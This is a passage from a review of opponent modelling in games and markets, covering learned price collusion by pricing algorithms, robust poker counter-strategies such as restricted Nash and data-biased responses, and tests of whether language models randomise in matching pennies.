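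The sellers chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00. The Nash price was 0.40, and the price that maximized joint profit was 0.80. Hansen and colleagues ran each market 500 times, for two million rounds each time, and looked at the last 1,000 rounds. When random variation in profits was large, the median price was 0.47. When it was small, the median was 0.75. The two sellers' prices were within one cent of each other in 69% of the runs with small variation, compared with 3% in the noisiest market.

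They prove why this happens for two prices and no noise. With prices of 3.33 and 5 in the running example, a seller earns 27.8 if it alone charges the low price and 16.7 if it alone charges the high one. If both charge the same price, each earns 22.2 at the low price or 25 at the high one. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Each seller tries both prices once in the first two rounds. Whether their choices matched or not, both now have the same record.
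2. The algorithm follows a fixed rule, so from the third round on, identical records lead to identical choices.
3. The sellers therefore never again see what happens when only one of them charges the low price. They compare 25 with 22.2, and the share of rounds at the low price falls towards zero.

Noise breaks this pattern by giving the two sellers different records, and so does choosing some prices at random. When each seller instead picked a random price in 1% of rounds and the price with the best average so far in the rest, the median was between 0.41 and 0.42 at every noise level.

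*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with results consistent with this. Learning programs that received data only on the profit from the price they charged ended up with high prices, but prices became competitive when the programs had full feedback, which includes the profits other prices would have earned. In the running example, a seller charging 5 would learn from full feedback that it could have earned 28.1 by charging 3.75.

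### Whether continued experiments restore competition

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) argues that high prices of this kind are fragile. Its sellers also estimate both slope and intercept, but they keep adding random, independent changes to their prices. If these changes shrink over time, average prices settle at a value that depends on chance. In three simulated runs with the same two sellers, prices ended near the competitive price in one run, near the joint-profit price in another, and between the two in the third.

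High prices were common only when both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered around the Nash price. Wu and Zeevi prove that under this imbalance, the seller who experiments more learns its best response to the other's average price, while the other generally keeps losing money because of its error, so each seller has a reason to experiment more than its rival. Wu and Zeevi predict that experiments will escalate until no seller reduces them over time, and prove that prices then converge to the Nash price if the experiments are large enough. Prices also converged in 18 simulated markets where the experiments were much smaller than the proof requires.

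In the running example, a seller who permanently experiments by randomly raising or lowering its price by 0.5 loses $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$ a round on average. A seller whose model includes the rival's price can shrink its experiments toward zero and still reach the Nash price, so Wu and Zeevi conclude that including rivals is the better strategy whatever the other sellers do.

Their comparison assumes that sellers who ignore rivals have already escalated their experiments and so earn less than the Nash profit. If such sellers got stuck at 5, they would earn more than the Nash profit. Even then, a seller who switched to the correct model while its rival kept the wrong one would raise its profit from 25 to 26.4. This supports Wu and Zeevi's advice to an individual firm but is less reassuring for buyers, because a firm whose profits rose after it installed the software has no obvious reason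 to look for a mistake.

The disagreement with Baek and colleagues stems from what sellers do after their initial experiments. Prices can stay high if sellers stop experimenting, but tend to fall to the Nash level if they continue independently. Independence matters because, according to Baek and colleagues, other recent studies find that prices remain high if sellers' experiments are correlated or if sellers imitate each other's prices. Wu and Zeevi cite a 2026 result by Cao and Hu that sellers who share one AI model can also end up with high prices, because the shared model makes their prices move together.

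### High prices that depend on punishment

Sellers can also keep prices high without any mistake, if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists usually reserve the word *collusion* for this case. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that programs can learn to collude this way by trial and error.

The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for every combination of situation and price. A program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random, and then adjusts the estimate according to the result. The situation included the sellers' recent prices, so a program could learn to respond to a rival's price cut. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, in which the same programs played each other until their behaviour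 settled.

The programs typically settled on prices well above the single-round Nash price and somewhat below the joint-profit price. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. With three or four sellers the effect was weaker but still substantial. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they couldn't communicate.

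The distinction matters in the running example, where a seller who cuts its price from 5 to 3.75 gains 3.1 in that round. If its rival responds with two rounds at 3.33, the seller earns 22.2 instead of 25 in each, and the total loss of 5.6 exceeds the gain. Staying at 5 is therefore better, so the high price can be part of an equilibrium between well-informed players. If the rival's model merely has the wrong slope, the cut is profitable and stays profitable as the rival's price drifts down to 4.55.

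An outsider could therefore test which mechanism is responsible by cutting one seller's price and watching the other's response. High prices alone don't show which it is, even for Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Programs with no memory of past actions, which can't punish anyone, restricted output even more than programs with memory. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had failed to learn a good strategy. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) likewise finds that Q-learning firms can get permanently stuck at high prices without communicating, and warns that tests for punishment can miss this.

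These two mechanisms do not cover every case. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues consider a seller who commits to a learning algorithm whose average regret falls to zero. If a second seller then roughly maximises its own profit against that algorithm, prices end up high, even though neither seller threatens the other.

A 2024 experiment used pricing programs built from language models. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* groups it with the work on learned punishment, not the work on statistical mistakes. The distinction matters for remedies because a seller that already accounts for its rival and keeps prices high to avoid a price war won't lower them when given a better demand model.

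### Slow learning and artificial markets

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that their programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change every 15 minutes, 200,000 rounds would take almost six years, and Hansen and colleagues' two million rounds would take 57 years. Demand and competitors would change long before the programs finished learning. A firm could train its program in a simulated market first, but the simulated rivals would be an opponent model, with the same risk of error.

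The objection is weaker for sellers who fit demand curves. In Baek and colleagues' rental market, most of the increase came within 50 rounds. A language model may not need a long trial period either, since it starts with general knowledge about pricing.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) objects that most of the simulations use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices. It also proves that a different class of learning algorithms converges to the Nash price, so the choice of algorithm matters. Simulations can therefore show that a harmful outcome is possible, but not how common it is.

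### Evidence from real markets

The most direct field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied in 2024. *Learning to Charge More* reports that adopting algorithmic pricing software raised profit margins only in markets with more than one station. If the software had merely helped each station understand its customers, margins should also have risen at stations without local competitors. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, but either a shared modelling error or learned punishment could explain it.

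Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of their mechanism in prices for 830 popular products on Amazon from 2014 and 2015. For each product, they measured the correlation between the two most prominent sellers' prices. These correlations clustered around 0 and 1, as in the simulations. They also estimated how steady demand was for each product from the flow of new reviews. Products with the steadiest demand tended to have more strongly correlated prices, and the two main sellers' prices for these products were also higher relative to other sellers' prices.

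This fits the prediction that high prices need low noise, but it is weak evidence. Hansen and colleagues couldn't see which algorithms the sellers used, what the products cost them or how demand responded to prices. A change in a shared wholesale cost would also make two sellers' prices move together.

Competition law offers buyers little protection against any of these mechanisms. According to *Learning to Charge More*, US law generally requires an agreement between firms. Two sellers who independently install the same faulty demand model have not made one. The paper notes that the algorithmic pricing cases so far have all alleged an agreement. In the Topkins case, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote software to carry this out. In the RealPage case, the Department of Justice alleged that landlords coordinated rents through software that pooled their private data.

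Some researchers have proposed that regulators audit the data that pricing algorithms collect, to check whether a seller's behaviour is plausibly competitive. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a 2025 simulation in which such an audit missed high prices because the auditor didn't know the sellers' true costs. The same could happen in the running example, where a unit cost of 2.5 would make the Nash price 5. A regulator who believed the sellers had that cost would conclude that they were competing normally.

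## What happens when a program plays against an estimated opponent

In poker, researchers can model one program, compute the best response to it, and then measure how that response performs against a different program. Johanson and colleagues did this in 2007 for two-player limit Texas hold'em. Johanson's master's thesis on the same work, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2007), explains the method in more detail.

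### Counting an opponent's actions

The method, *frequentist best response*, has four steps:

1. **Observe.** The opponent plays the full game, often for 5 million hands, and the researchers see every card, including those of players who fold.
2. **Simplify.** Computing a best response in the full game would take too long. The researchers therefore sort the possible hands in each betting round into five groups by strength, which leaves about 6.45 billion game states.
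3. **Count.** They model the opponent by counting how often it folded, called or raised at each information set in the simplified game. Where they have no observations, they assume that it calls.
4. **Respond.** They compute the best response to this model in the simplified game and use it in the full one.

The results depend heavily on whom the opponent plays during observation. Johanson found that watching PsOpti4, an early near-equilibrium program, play a copy of itself didn't produce an effective counter-strategy, even over a large number of hands. PsOpti4 considers at most three bets in a round and miscounts the pot if someone makes a fourth. Neither copy ever makes a fourth bet, so this flaw never appears in their games. The researchers instead had PsOpti4 play a simple player that never folds and calls or raises with equal probability, which forces PsOpti4 into many more positions.

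The amount of data needed depends on how weak the opponent is. 10,000 hands were enough to produce a counter-strategy that beat A80, a very weak program, but just breaking even against S2298, a near-equilibrium program, took 600,000.

### A good response to the wrong opponent

Johanson and colleagues computed best responses to seven programs and played each response against all seven and against CFR5, a near-equilibrium program. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, where a small bet is the fixed bet size in the first two rounds. A player who always folds loses 750.

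| Strategy | Against the modelled program | Against CFR5 | Average against all eight | Average without the modelled program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to PsOpti4 | +137 | −210 | −129 | −167 |
| Response to PsOpti6 | +330 | −97 | −14 | −63 |
| Response to A60 | +2,170 | −620 | −142 | −472 |
| Response to A80 | +1,048 | −331 | −148 | −318 |
| Response to S1239 | +106 | −87 | +3 | −11 |
| Response to S1399 | +118 | −109 | −11 | −30 |
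| Response to S2298 | +33 | −41 | +2 | −2 |
| CFR5 | – | 0 | +56 | – |

Every response beats the program it was computed for, and by more than CFR5 does. CFR5 wins 93 from A60, for example, while the response to A60 wins 2,170. But most responses lose to most other opponents. Even A60, a weak program, beats the responses to all six other programs.

Whether a response is worth using depends on how likely the model is to be right. Suppose the opponent is A60 with probability $q$ and CFR5 otherwise. The response to A60 earns $2170q - 620(1-q)$ on average, while playing CFR5 earns $93q$, so the response is better if $q$ is above 0.23. For S2298, the threshold is 0.72. Exploiting a very weak opponent can therefore be worthwhile even if the model is probably wrong, but a strong opponent requires much more confidence.

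Even a small difference between the model and the opponent can remove most of the benefit of having a model. S1239 and S1399 came from the same equilibrium computation, which ran longer for one than for the other. The correct response to S1239 wins 106 from it, while the response to S1399 wins 75. CFR5 wins 70 from S1239 without any model, so the correct model adds 36 and the slightly wrong one adds only 5. Johanson also describes A60 and A80 as very similar, but the response to A60 loses 701 to A80, and the response to A80 loses 557 to A60.

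These results don't measure how exploitable the responses are, because the eight opponents were not designed to beat them. The loss of 701 shows only that the response to A60 is at least that exploitable. The averages also depend on which programs the researchers included, and they weight each program equally, although a player in a real competition might meet some types of opponent far more often than others.

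The wins against the modelled programs understate how exploitable those programs are, because some weaknesses don't show up in the simplified game. With eight groups of hands per round instead of five, the response to PsOpti4 wins 167 instead of 137. But a player in a real match doesn't see folded cards and can't watch the opponent play millions of hands against a partner chosen to reveal its weaknesses.

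Johanson and colleagues also ran a *held-out* test, against opponents they had not used to build the counter-strategies. They combined four of the best responses into a team and used a UCB algorithm, like the one in Hansen and colleagues' pricing simulations, to choose between them during matches of 1,000 hands. Against the four modelled programs, the team won more on average than CFR5, but only because it won so much from A80. It did worse than CFR5 against each of the other three, because it lost more by trying the wrong responses than it gained from the right one. It also did worse than CFR5 against the two held-out programs, which were developed elsewhere, though it still beat both.

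Johanson and colleagues proposed restricted Nash responses, which rely only partly on the opponent model. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) looked for responses that limit losses when the data are misleading or the opponent has changed.

### Programs that learn to exploit

A program can learn from many opponents how to adapt during a match, instead of preparing a response to one opponent. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network that reads all the completed hands of the current session before it acts. It trained against three groups: a league of its strongest past versions, a wider collection of past versions, and hand-written weak players, such as one that almost always raises and another that almost always folds.

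They tested AlphaExploitem in Leduc hold'em and in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards. The next table gives average winnings per hand in big blinds, the standard unit of betting. The last column shows AlphaExploitem's winnings divided by those of a best response to each opponent, averaged over the group.

| Opponents | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem | Best response | AlphaExploitem's share |
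|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 8 seen in training | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.53 | 72% |
| Leduc, 12 unseen | 0.53 | 1.16 | 1.92 | 60% |
| Kuhn, 7 seen in training | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 94% |
| Kuhn, 7 unseen | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 49% |

Against unseen opponents, AlphaExploitem won a smaller share of what a best response would have won than it did against familiar ones, in both Kuhn and Leduc poker. In Kuhn, the share fell by almost half. Murgoci and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AlphaExploitem exploits unseen opponents as well as familiar ones. In Leduc it did win slightly more from the unseen opponents, but they were also easier to exploit.

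AlphaExploitem still won more than equilibrium play in all four groups, partly by adapting. When the researchers hid the previous hands from the same trained network, its winnings in Leduc fell to 0.54 against familiar opponents and 0.52 against unseen ones.

StratFormer, the program by Caen and colleagues, had more mixed results. They generated 50 training opponents by distorting an equilibrium strategy for Leduc, for instance to make it call or raise too often. The network first learned to predict opponents' actions while following the equilibrium strategy itself. It then learned to move towards a best response, going further against more exploitable opponents.

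Against 12 unseen opponents from the same generator, StratFormer won 0.106 big blinds per hand more on average than equilibrium play. But it gained 0.821 against one extremely aggressive opponent, and without that opponent the average gain is 0.041. Against the six opponents with an exploitability of 0.34 or less, it did slightly worse on average than equilibrium play.

StratFormer did worst against a player who calls somewhat too often, winning 0.171 less than equilibrium play did. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much, which is a mistake against someone who rarely folds. They conclude that the program must learn how to use its predictions of an opponent as well as make them accurately.

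Both papers test safety by playing the trained program against an equilibrium strategy, and neither reports the program's exploitability. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc, and StratFormer did 0.05 worse than the equilibrium strategy did with the same cards. These results are weak evidence of safety, because a player who always chooses paper in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even against equilibrium play.

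Broader training seems to make exploitation less brittle. Against unseen opponents, both programs did better on average than equilibrium play, whereas most of the 2007 responses lost to most programs they hadn't modelled. But the training opponents are an implicit opponent model, and the unseen opponents were close relatives of them. StratFormer's came from the same generator with new random numbers, and AlphaExploitem's Leduc opponents were new combinations or variations of familiar styles. Across the two papers, all but one of the test opponents kept a fixed strategy, and the other switched between two strategies every 50 hands. The tests therefore don't show how either program would do against an opponent that adapts to its play.

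### Language models in matching pennies

An opponent can also estimate how a language model plays. Joshua Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a variant of matching pennies. The row player's payoff comes first, in multiples of a base prize, and $k$ is 2, 4 or 8:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $k$, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time whatever the value of $k$, because Left and Right are equally good for the column player only at that frequency. The column player chooses Left with probability $1/k$. If the row player always chooses Top, the column player can easily exploit this by always choosing Right, earning 2 instead of the equilibrium 1.5, a gain of one third.

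The prompts described a single choice against "another participant" and didn't tell the models to randomise. When $k$ was 8, models that reasoned before answering chose Top at least 95% of the time, close to the 96% that an earlier study found for people. In many of their answers, the models worked out the equilibrium probabilities correctly and then picked a single action.

When $k$ was 2, the models' overall choices looked balanced only because Foster had varied the order of the actions in the prompt. As the row player, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, so an opponent who knew the order could have predicted every choice.

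To measure what an opponent could gain, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt in half, using one half to choose the opponent's best action and the other to calculate what that action would earn. Using the same replies for both would make even a perfectly random player look exploitable, because the action would be chosen partly for noise in those replies. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart.

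Suppose $k$ is 2 and the row player chooses at random. In five replies, the more common action appears 69% of the time on average. A column player who responds to that action and is scored on the same five replies appears to earn 1.69 instead of 1.5, a gain of 12.5%. On five new replies, the same response earns 1.5 on average. With 20 replies in each half, scoring on the same data would still produce a false gain of about 6%. Foster's sample sizes were five for the commercial models and 20 for the models with downloadable weights.

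The next table shows the opponent's gain on the held-out replies as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game. In the second condition, the models could request random numbers between 0 and 1. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Without a randomiser | With a randomiser |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 [4.0, 9.2] |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 [2.1, 5.8] |
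| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 [−1.9, 9.3] |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 [8.9, 13.3] |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 [−7.3, 4.3] |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 [10.1, 17.3] |

Nemotron's 56.2% comes largely from the fact that, as the column player, it tends to choose whichever action the prompt lists first. When that action is Left and $k$ is 8, an opponent who chooses Top earns almost 8 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1.875.

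Haiku's negative figure means that the actions chosen using one half of the replies earned slightly less than the equilibrium payoff on the other half. Foster kept such results because dropping them would bring back the bias that splitting the data removes. The intervals for Haiku and Luna include zero, but this doesn't show that either model is safe, because an opponent with only five replies to learn from will sometimes choose the wrong action. Foster estimates that an opponent who knew the exact probabilities might gain up to 14.3% against Haiku and 18.5% against Luna.

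The randomiser helped only when models used it. Haiku requested a number in nearly every decision. Gemma 4 requested one in 98% of decisions when $k$ was 2, but in only 7% when $k$ was 4 or 8. In those games it kept choosing Top almost every time. In a separate task without an opponent, Foster told the models which probabilities to use. All six followed them closely with the randomiser, but without it, models that reasoned first almost always chose the more likely action when the probabilities were unequal. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had already reported that language models struggle to follow stated probabilities.

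An opponent may not need many observations of the particular copy it faces. Without a randomiser, two copies of the same model given the same prompt as row player agreed at least 83% of the time in every version of the game, except for Gemini when $k$ was 4. A rival could therefore study one customer's copy and use what it learned against another's.

Foster's evidence is limited because he decided how to measure exploitability after reading the replies, and because each game was a single choice with no real money at stake. Also, the game is zero-sum (up to a constant) only when $k$ is 2, so in the other versions an opponent's gain need not equal the model's loss.

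Held-out scoring can also miss a real weakness if the opponent model doesn't account for it. In another version of the task, which had no opponent, Foster showed the models their own earlier choices and told them to choose each action half the time. Five of the six came close to equal totals by switching actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. Frequency counts ignore this order, but an opponent who always predicted a switch would usually be right.

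*String Seed of Thought* (2025) tested a language model against opponents that do look for such patterns. The model played 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that could see both players' past moves, while the model could not. The model tried to vary its moves, but they still had biases that the programs exploited. A prompting method that made its choices more random improved its scores.

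## Counter-strategies that allow for a wrong model

In the running rock-paper-scissors example, constant paper gains 0.10 a round if the opponent model is right but can lose 1 a round if the opponent adapts, while the even mixture averages 0 whatever the opponent does. A player who only partly trusts the model can compromise by tossing a biased coin to choose between them, but other strategies gain more against the model for the same risk.

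### Safe best responses

A strategy is *ε-safe* if its exploitability is at most ε. A *safe best response* is the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against the model. The player decides how much it is willing to lose in the worst case, then exploits the model as far as that limit allows.

In the example, if the player starts from one third each and moves probability from scissors to paper, each 0.01 moved raises the payoff against the model by 0.002 and the exploitability by 0.01. Once the player chooses rock one third of the time and paper two thirds, no scissors is left, and any more paper has to replace rock. Each further 0.01 then raises the payoff by only 0.001 but the exploitability by 0.02. The same increase in exploitability therefore adds four times as much payoff against the model in the first stage as in the second.

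| Strategy | Against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Constant paper in a third of rounds, even mixture otherwise | 0.033 | 0.33 |
| One third rock, two thirds paper | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.10 | 1 |

Playing rock one third of the time and paper two thirds of the time keeps two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the exploitability, while the coin toss with the same exploitability keeps only one third of the gain.

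Johanson and Bowling report that before their work, researchers had computed safe best responses only for rock-paper-scissors, because the original method is infeasible in large games. Researchers found a practical alternative by changing the game.

### The restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues modify the game so that the opponent has to follow the model $\hat y$ with probability $p$ and can otherwise use any strategy. The player can't tell which is happening. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is a *restricted Nash response*. At $p = 0$ it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model. For example, if a player has a model of an old version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way, it would set $p$ to 0.75.

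When the opponent is free to choose, it picks whatever is worst for the player. The restricted Nash response is therefore the strategy $x$ that maximises

$$p\,u(x,\hat y) + (1-p)\,[\,v - e(x)\,],$$

where $v$ is the value of the game and $e(x)$ is the exploitability of $x$.

In rock-paper-scissors, this produces three different responses:

- **$p$ below 5/6:** one third each. The model alone makes the opponent play rock in $0.40p$ of rounds, which is less than a third. The opponent can use its free rounds to make its overall play even, so there is nothing to exploit.
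- **$p$ between 5/6 and 20/21:** one third rock and two thirds paper. The opponent can no longer hide its preference for rock, but it can play scissors often enough in its free rounds to make constant paper a poor choice.
- **$p$ above 20/21:** always paper.

If the chance that the opponent has adapted is 1 in 11, constant paper breaks even and the hedged mixture earns 0.03 a round. Constant paper is the best choice only if the chance is below 1 in 21.

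Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response with $p$ above zero is also a safe best response. The argument takes three steps:

1. Let $x$ be a restricted Nash response, let ε be its exploitability, and let $x'$ be any other strategy whose exploitability is ε or less.
2. Since $x$ maximises the expression above, its total is at least as high as the total for $x'$.
3. The second term of the expression is no higher for $x$ than for $x'$, because $x'$ is no more exploitable. The first term must therefore be at least as high for $x$, which means that $x$ earns at least as much against the model.

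Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, add a limit on the risk. An equilibrium strategy would give the expression a value of at least $v$, so a restricted Nash response must do so too. Rearranging gives

$$e(x) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,g(x,\hat y),$$

where $g(x,\hat y)$ is the exploitation of the model. At $p = 0.5$, the player can never lose more to its worst opponent than it would gain from the modelled one. The limit is often loose. For the hedged mixture at $p = 0.9$ it is 0.6, and the actual exploitability is 0.33.

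### Hedged responses in poker

Johanson and colleagues computed restricted Nash responses to the same seven poker programs for which they had computed best responses. They chose $p$ separately for each program so that the response's exploitability in the simplified game was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The restricted responses' average winnings against all eight opponents ranged from +43 to +78, compared with −148 to +3 for the best responses and +56 for CFR5, the near-equilibrium program.

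The next table separates each response's winnings against the program it modelled from its average against the other seven opponents.

| Modelled program | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | CFR5 against it | Restricted response against the other seven | CFR5 against the same seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | 37 | 59 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | 32 | 46 |
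| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | 7 | 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | 11 | 58 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | 52 | 54 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | 50 | 54 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | 57 | 62 |

Every restricted response won more than CFR5 against the program it modelled and less on average against the others. The shortfall was small for the three S programs but large for A60 and A80. Hedged responses therefore still do worse than CFR5 when the model is wrong, but by far less than the best responses, which lost up to 472 on average to programs they hadn't modelled.

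A player can use a restricted response when it is much less sure of its model than a best response requires. If the opponent is either A60 or CFR5, the restricted response to A60 earns more than equilibrium play once the chance of facing A60 exceeds 8%, compared with 23% for the best response. Above about 27%, the best response earns more than the restricted one. For S2298, whose weaknesses are small, the restricted response earns the most of the three strategies when the chance of facing S2298 is between 44% and 94%.

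Against S1239, the restricted response won slightly more than the best response. This could happen because the best response was optimal only against a model of S1239 in a simplified game, and may have exploited weaknesses that the real program didn't have. Restricted responses were also less affected by small differences between the model and the opponent. The restricted response to the closely related S1399 won 105 from S1239, only 6 less than the restricted response to S1239 itself. The same substitution reduced the best response's winnings by 31.

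Johanson and colleagues also combined four restricted responses into a team, using the same algorithm as in their test of best responses to choose among them during a match. The team didn't lose to any of its six opponents, and it beat the two held-out programs by more than CFR5 did.

### Better against the model, worse against the opponent

The proof that restricted Nash responses are safe best responses concerns winnings against the model. Johanson and Bowling measured how well these responses do against the real opponent when the model is built from a limited number of observations. Their opponent resembled Orange, a program designed for a version of poker in which the winner receives 7% extra. That made it slightly too aggressive for the normal game, though no strategy in the simplified game could win more than 28 thousandths of a bet per hand from it.

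They built a model from one million hands and computed responses for nine values of $p$ from 0 to 1. As $p$ rose, the responses won more from the model, but against the real opponent, higher values eventually led to markedly worse results. This is the clearest measurement of Goodhart's law in opponent modelling, because the researchers could vary how hard they optimised and measure both the proxy and the goal. However, it involves only one opponent, which had very little to exploit. Against a much weaker program, such as A60, a response could lose part of its advantage to errors in the model and still win by a wide margin.

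When Johanson and Bowling used fewer than 100,000 hands of data, raising $p$ made the response more exploitable. The response also earned less against the real opponent than equilibrium play did, so a player who trusted such a model would have been worse off even if the opponent never adapted.

As with PsOpti4, even a million hands that the opponent played against a copy of itself were useless, because the model had to assume a call in every position those hands never reached. The useful data came from matches against Probe, the same simple player that never folds.

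### Confidence that varies with the data

A single value of $p$ treats every part of the model as equally reliable. In poker, a player may have seen an opponent's first decision in a hand thousands of times, but some later decisions only once or never. Johanson and Bowling's *data-biased response* therefore gives each information set its own level of confidence.

Let $c(I)$ be the confidence at information set $I$. In the modified game, the opponent chooses action $a$ there with probability

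$$y(I,a) = c(I)\,\hat y(I,a) + [1-c(I)]\,z(I,a),$$

where $\hat y$ is the model and $z$ is any strategy the opponent likes. The player again uses its equilibrium strategy for the modified game. If it has never seen the opponent act at $I$, it sets $c(I)$ to zero and prepares for the worst there, so it no longer needs to assume that the opponent always calls.

Johanson and Bowling tested four rules for setting the confidence from the number of observations $n$. Each had a maximum, $P_{\max}$, which they varied in the same way as $p$:

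| Rule | Confidence after $n$ observations | Did higher confidence hurt results against the real opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | $P_{\max}$ from the first observation | Yes |
| Ten-step | Zero below 10 observations, then $P_{\max}$ | No |
| Linear | Rises evenly to $P_{\max}$ at 10 | No |
| Curve | $P_{\max} \times n/(n+1)$ | No |

The failure of the one-step rule helps explain the earlier results. This rule ignores the model wherever there is no data, so the assumption about calling can't have caused the failure. The remaining errors come from information sets with only a few observations, where chance has a large effect on the frequencies. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the player has removed one source of extremal Goodhart but is still subject to regressional Goodhart.

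The linear rule also worked with little data. With 100 or 1,000 hands, it gained only slightly more than equilibrium play, but its responses were also only slightly more exploitable as long as $P_{\max}$ was below 1. It even made a profit when its data came from hands the opponent had played against itself, though a smaller one than with data from matches with Probe.

Johanson and Bowling justify the curve theoretically by proving that if $c(I) = n/(n+s)$, the response is the best choice for a player whose initial opinion at each information set is worth at most $s$ imaginary observations, and who wants to do well even if that opinion is as misleading as possible. Suppose $s$ is 1 and the opponent has folded three times out of four. The confidence is 0.8, so the player allows for any folding probability between 0.60 and 0.80. After 300 folds in 400 observations, the range shrinks to 0.748–0.751.

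That range is much too narrow to cover sampling error, because even after 400 observations, an observed frequency is typically off by about 0.02. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can mislead a player. The game has a single decision, so a data-biased response is a restricted Nash response with $p = n/(n+s)$. Suppose $s$ is 1 and the opponent has played rock 12 times in 30 rounds, and paper and scissors 9 times each. The confidence is then 30/31, which is above 20/21, so the player always plays paper. But an opponent who plays each action with probability one third will play some action at least 12 times in about three quarters of 30-round samples.

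If confidence were capped at 0.9, the player would never choose constant paper here. A cap also helps when the opponent may have changed strategy, because the player can't tell from the number of observations how many are out of date.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All these methods accept some possible loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game on average over a match. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

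Their method keeps a running credit, $k$, which starts at zero. The credit grows when the opponent makes a mistake that would cost it something even against equilibrium play, which they call a *gift*. In each round, the player may use any strategy whose exploitability is at most $k$. It then updates the credit:

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t, \tau_t) - v.$$

Here $x_t$ is the strategy the player used, and $\tau_t$ is the opponent strategy that is worst for the player among those that fit what the player observed. In poker, the player therefore assumes that the opponent would have played perfectly in every position that didn't arise. The calculation uses the average payoff of $x_t$ instead of the money the player won, so the player can't mistake good luck in its own random choices for a gift.

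The credit can never become negative, because the player never risks more credit than it has. The credit also never overstates how far the player's average winnings exceed the value of the game, so those winnings are at least that value. This holds even if the opponent deliberately makes mistakes to encourage the player to take risks.

The rule doesn't help in rock-paper-scissors. The even mixture earns zero against every opponent, so no action is a mistake against it and the credit stays at zero. Suppose the opponent could also pass, losing 1 point whatever the player does. After one pass, the player has a credit of 1 and can risk playing paper for a round. If the opponent plays rock, the credit rises to 2, but if it plays scissors, the credit returns to zero and the player goes back to mixing evenly. Real games differ in how many such gifts they allow, but poker has plenty, such as folding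 the best possible hand.

A 2004 algorithm described by Jeary and Turrini adds a small allowance to the credit each round, so it permits some exploitation even without gifts. If the allowance is $1/t$ in round $t$, it totals about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, or 0.0075 a round. The average allowance shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer, so the algorithm guarantees the value of the game only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

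Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for a large game such as no-limit Texas hold'em. Jeary and Turrini instead start from an approximate equilibrium strategy and replace $v$ with that strategy's worst-case payoff. This guarantees the player at least that payoff on average.

This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock 0.30, paper 0.35 and scissors 0.35, which has a worst-case payoff of −0.05. An opponent who plays each action one third of the time makes no mistakes, but the player's credit still grows by 0.05 a round on average. After about 20 rounds, the player has enough credit to play paper with certainty for one round, and it loses 1 point if the opponent plays scissors. Its original strategy would have lost only 0.05 on average in that round.

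### Checking a strategy before playing it

Instead of relying on how it constructed a strategy, a player can calculate the strategy's exploitability before using it. Li and Huang built a program that does this during a match. It has a fixed budget for exploitability, which in their main experiment was 0.15 chips per hand, and works as follows:

1. **Observe.** The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in 12 groups of similar situations.
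2. **Detect.** It looks for action frequencies that clearly differ from equilibrium play. The statistical test allows for repeated checking, and limits the chance of any false alarm in a match to 5% under simplifying assumptions.
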